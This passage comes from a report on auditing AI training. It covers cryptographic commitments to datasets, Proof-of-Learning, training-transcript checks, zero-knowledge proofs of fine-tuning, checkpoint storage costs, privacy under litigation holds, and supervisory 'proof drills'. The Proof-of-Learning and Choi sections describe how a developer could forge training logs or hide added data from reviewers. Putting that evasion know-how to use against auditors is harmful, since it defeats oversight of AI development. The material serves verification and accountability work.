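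10,000 → 5,000 → 2,500 → 1,250 → 625 → 313 → 157 → 79 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5 → 3 → 2 → 1

Tamarisk gives the 32-byte root to a timestamping service. If the regulator later asks about one file, the company provides the file, its position in the list, and the hash it was paired with at each of the 14 steps, which adds 14 × 32 = 448 bytes. The regulator hashes the file, combines the result with the first of the 14 hashes, hashes again, and repeats this with the remaining 13. If the final result equals the root, the file was in the collection. Changing a single character in any file would have produced a different root.

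A single file may contain millions of web pages, and a regulator who asks about a forum needs entries for individual pages. Proofs stay short even with that many entries, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. With ten billion documents, a proof would need 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes.

If the timestamping service received the root on 1 March 2025, the file existed in this form by that date. The root doesn't prove that the list was complete, since Tamarisk could have left out a folder of forum posts before computing it. It also doesn't prove that any training run read the file. A dishonest company could register two lists, one with the posts and one without, and later show whichever suited it. If someone had labelled a pirated book as licensed, the tree would preserve the false label.

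### Proving that a training run took place

A list of training data may be incomplete or unused, so a developer has to connect the data to a particular training run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this, mainly so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the data used in each step, and hashes of that data. A reviewer loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and measures how far the result is from the saved weights. Rounding differences between machines usually prevent an exact match, so the reviewer accepts any result within a set distance.

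The segments have to be short because these differences accumulate. Jia and colleagues retrained a small image classifier with the same starting weights, data and order. By the end, the distance between its weights and the original's was about 96% of the distance between two separately trained models. When they checked one step at a time, the figure was 0.1%. Saving checkpoints about once per pass through the data, which is common practice, still kept the segments short enough for a useful comparison.

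To save computing, the reviewer checks only the largest changes between checkpoints, where Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to be easiest to find. A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues, nearly all of whom had worked on the original proposal, published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). It showed that someone with only the finished model could fake such a log with less computing than training takes. The check allows for rounding differences, which leaves room for false steps, and a forger who knows how the reviewer selects segments can influence which ones the reviewer checks. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how training works.

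A regulator also has to consider a dishonest developer who has a real training log and plenty of computing power, and who wants to hide part of the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed checks for this situation in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer hands over a training transcript, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines as the settings, the sequence of data and the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original training, so Choi and colleagues look for signs of a false transcript that take less computing power to check.

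One check ties the training run to its dataset before training starts. A program hashes all the data and combines the result with a number the developer chooses. This produces the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later replaces even one document in the transcript, the seed changes and the new order no longer fits the checkpoints. The check would also expose a company that had registered two lists of data, because only one would produce the order the run followed.

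Another check uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well for a while after training on it. For each checkpoint, the reviewer measures the model's errors on a 1% sample of the data it had supposedly just trained on. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the usual improvement is missing. The new checks add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run, not counting any suspicious segments that the reviewer decides to repeat.

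Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on public checkpoints of models with up to a billion. They could detect when a log combined two different runs and when a developer had left out even a small share of a segment's data.

Secretly added data is much harder to detect, because a reviewer can't test for documents they don't know about. A large addition to one segment causes a suspicious jump in the weights, but a modest amount of extra data spread over a few segments would go unnoticed. Choi and colleagues therefore write that the method can't yet detect copyright violations, and it probably wouldn't reveal that data from one patients' forum had been added either. The protection against swapped datasets doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. It therefore couldn't have covered Tamarisk's reward change.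 The reviewer also needs to see the developer's data, code and weights, and to have hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that disclosure, because they let a developer show a reviewer that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here, the statement would be that the developer started with certain weights, applied the declared training steps to the data behind a certain root, and ended with the released weights. If the proof covers every step, undeclared data can't have entered along the way, which is a much stronger guarantee than a reviewer can get from samples.

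The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first cryptographically commits to its training data and model weights and proves that the weights were trained on that data. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation of their choice. In principle, a regulator could learn how many documents came from a particular forum without seeing any of them.

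The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove how a model was trained. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, training is far harder to prove than a single answer because it takes so long, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the last. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that researchers have therefore started with a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated proofs of this fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion weights.

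*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that each training step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds to prove. At that rate, a short run of 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours to prove. The reviewer receives a single proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes and can check it in less than 0.2 seconds. The proof system requires simplified arithmetic, which made the models slightly worse at predicting text.

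Pre-training a large model is far beyond the scale of these demonstrations, since each step changes all the weights and may process millions of tokens. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) estimates the computing time for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights by timing individual operations on artificial data, one 512-token text at a time, and adding up the results.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes another type of proof, which doesn't require more computation as the number of training steps grows. It certifies that a checkpoint achieves a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor. This might help settle a dispute about a model's performance, but not one about which data its developer used.

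For now, a large developer has to rely on signed logs, saved checkpoints and spot checks. Even a full proof of fine-tuning would not cover the original model's history.

### What storage costs

Checkpoints are by far the largest part of the minimum set. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights take up 2 terabytes, at two bytes each. To resume training from a checkpoint, engineers also need the optimizer state, the numbers the training algorithm uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. For each weight, a common setup stores a more precise copy and two running averages, at four bytes each. This brings a full checkpoint to 14 bytes per weight, or about 14 terabytes.

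Assume, for illustration, that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month:

| Material | Size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 full checkpoints | 1,400 TB | $336,000 |
| 10 full checkpoints, and only the weights of the other 90 | 320 TB | $76,800 |
| 15 trillion tokens of training text, at four bytes each | 60 TB | $14,400 |
| A list of 10 billion documents, at 200 bytes each | 2 TB | $480 |

Keeping the smaller set of checkpoints for ten years would cost $768,000. By comparison, Anthropic says that restarting a single run in 2022 cost about $5 million. The list of documents would be the most useful item for answering the regulator's question about the forum, and it costs far less to keep than the checkpoints.

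A reviewer can compare a model's behaviour at different times, or test what it had memorised, using copies of the weights alone. Repeating a segment of training requires the full checkpoint from the start of that segment. If the developer knew in advance which ten full checkpoints it would keep, it could hide activity in segments that start from the other checkpoints. To prevent this, the developer could keep all 100 until the run ends and then let an outsider choose ten at random. Storing all 100 costs $28,000 a month in this example, so keeping them for a few extra weeks is affordable.

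Rerunning training costs much more than storing the checkpoints. If the 100 checkpoints are evenly spaced, rerunning one segment to check it takes 1% of the original computing, or $1 million for a $100 million run.

### Privacy, lawsuits and slower research

The main reason to limit logs is privacy rather than money. Conversations with a chatbot can include medical details, legal problems and other people's secrets, and a court can treat them all as potential evidence. On 13 May 2025, in the newspapers' case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told the company to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. The newspapers were worried about losing evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, but the order affected a vast number of people who had nothing to do with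 the case.

OpenAI objected, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September, and in October Wang approved the parties' agreement formally ending the order. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion schedule, but it still had to keep the conversations it had already saved and continue preserving those from certain accounts the newspapers had identified.

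The parties later worked with a sample of 20 million conversations. If OpenAI had set aside a random sample from the start, with personal details removed, the newspapers might have had less reason to ask for everything, though they might still have objected that a sample could miss rare cases of copying.

Most of the minimum set contains no user text. Tamarisk needs only the time and a configuration number to establish which version answered a request. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing such details instead of conversations where possible, and their software records hashes of requests and answers. If the user who received the dangerous advice still has a copy, a matching hash would confirm the copy is genuine, even after Tamarisk has deleted its own. But hashing alone doesn't make text anonymous, because anyone with access to the log can guess a short message, hash the guess and look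 for a match. The company should therefore mix a secret key into each hash and store the key separately.

Retention periods can also vary with the sensitivity and size of the material. Hashes, configuration histories and approvals are small and contain little personal information apart from staff names, so a company could keep them for ten years, as EU law requires for some documentation. It could keep the training data and selected checkpoints while the model is in use and for a few years afterwards. Ordinary conversations could expire after 30 days, unless a complaint or safety alert gives the company a reason to keep one. Tamarisk's regulator wrote sixteen months after the conversation, so under this schedule the text might be gone, but the company could still identify the exact system that produced it.

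Some material is too sensitive for daily access and too important to delete, such as a dataset involved in a dispute. A company can encrypt it and give part of the key to an independent custodian, so that no one can open the archive alone. Every opening should create its own log entry. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for training transcripts. The developer would give the reviewer only hashes, but supply the full data and weights on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust.

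Sealed storage protects against curious employees and reduces the damage from leaks, but a court can still order the company to open the archive. Lawyers may therefore object to the minimum set, and Anthropic's experience with its book catalogues supports their concern. An engineer's blunt objection could be still more useful to a plaintiff, even if the engineer turned out to be wrong. Staff who know this may stop writing objections down.

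Better records also protect honest companies, which can use them to back up statements like Anthropic's about its halted run. But this benefit is uncertain and comes later, while the legal risk is obvious immediately, so companies are unlikely to keep enough records voluntarily. A rule for all large developers would at least stop the careful ones from being at a disadvantage.

Legislators could also limit how plaintiffs may use certain records. US law already keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, though the underlying facts remain available. Similar protection for written safety objections would encourage candour, but it would also make some justified claims harder to prove.

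Researchers' more practical complaint is that logging slows them down. Padovani and colleagues say teams neglect it because collecting very detailed records can slow the software, connecting the tools takes work, and the benefits may not be apparent for a long time. Ojewale and colleagues reduce the work by attaching their logger to a training program with a few lines of code, but they demonstrate it on a small example library, which can't show how it would affect a run on thousands of chips.

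The burden on people matters more, and a company can reduce it by asking for written reasons only when a change is about to enter a released model. An engineer who tries forty reward settings would then write one reason, and the software would still record all forty runs. Amironesei and Dunietz add that thorough documentation can speed up later work because colleagues spend less time looking for information.

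### Practising with one case

A company can buy all the right tools and still discover during an investigation that nobody connected them. In March 2026, Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposed a test in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. A supervisor picks a recent case in which an AI system influenced an outcome, such as a safety complaint it ranked as low priority. The company then has a fixed time to produce a file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses, with the limit depending on the risk.

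The file has to show what went into the system, what came out, what staff did with the result, and when. It must also identify the model, instructions and settings in use at the time, and include approvals for any important changes. The company has to trace the information that shaped the outcome to its source, name the person responsible for reviewing the case, and explain any changes it made afterwards. If the company can't produce the file, it has to fix the gap, and the supervisor tests it again. The supervisor doesn't treat a missing file as proof of wrongdoing.

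One drill won't find most problems. If a company can't reconstruct 10% of its cases, a drill on one randomly chosen case has a 10% chance of revealing this, and twelve monthly drills have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²). The supervisor has to choose the cases for these figures to hold, because a company would tend to choose those with tidy records.

Bouzoukas designed the drill for recent decisions by deployed systems, so it would need two additions for AI developers. A supervisor should sometimes request a case that is a year or two old, because a recent one doesn't show whether records survive routine deletion and staff turnover. The supervisor should also ask about the model's development, for example by picking one published test score or one change to the reward.

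In September 2025, Tamarisk could have run a drill in which staff tried to establish which system prompt was in use on 14 August. They would have found that their web page kept no history of edits. But the August backups were only a few weeks old then, and the person who had made the last change probably still remembered it. In a drill on the April reward change, someone would have checked the chat messages about seven months before the chat program deleted them.
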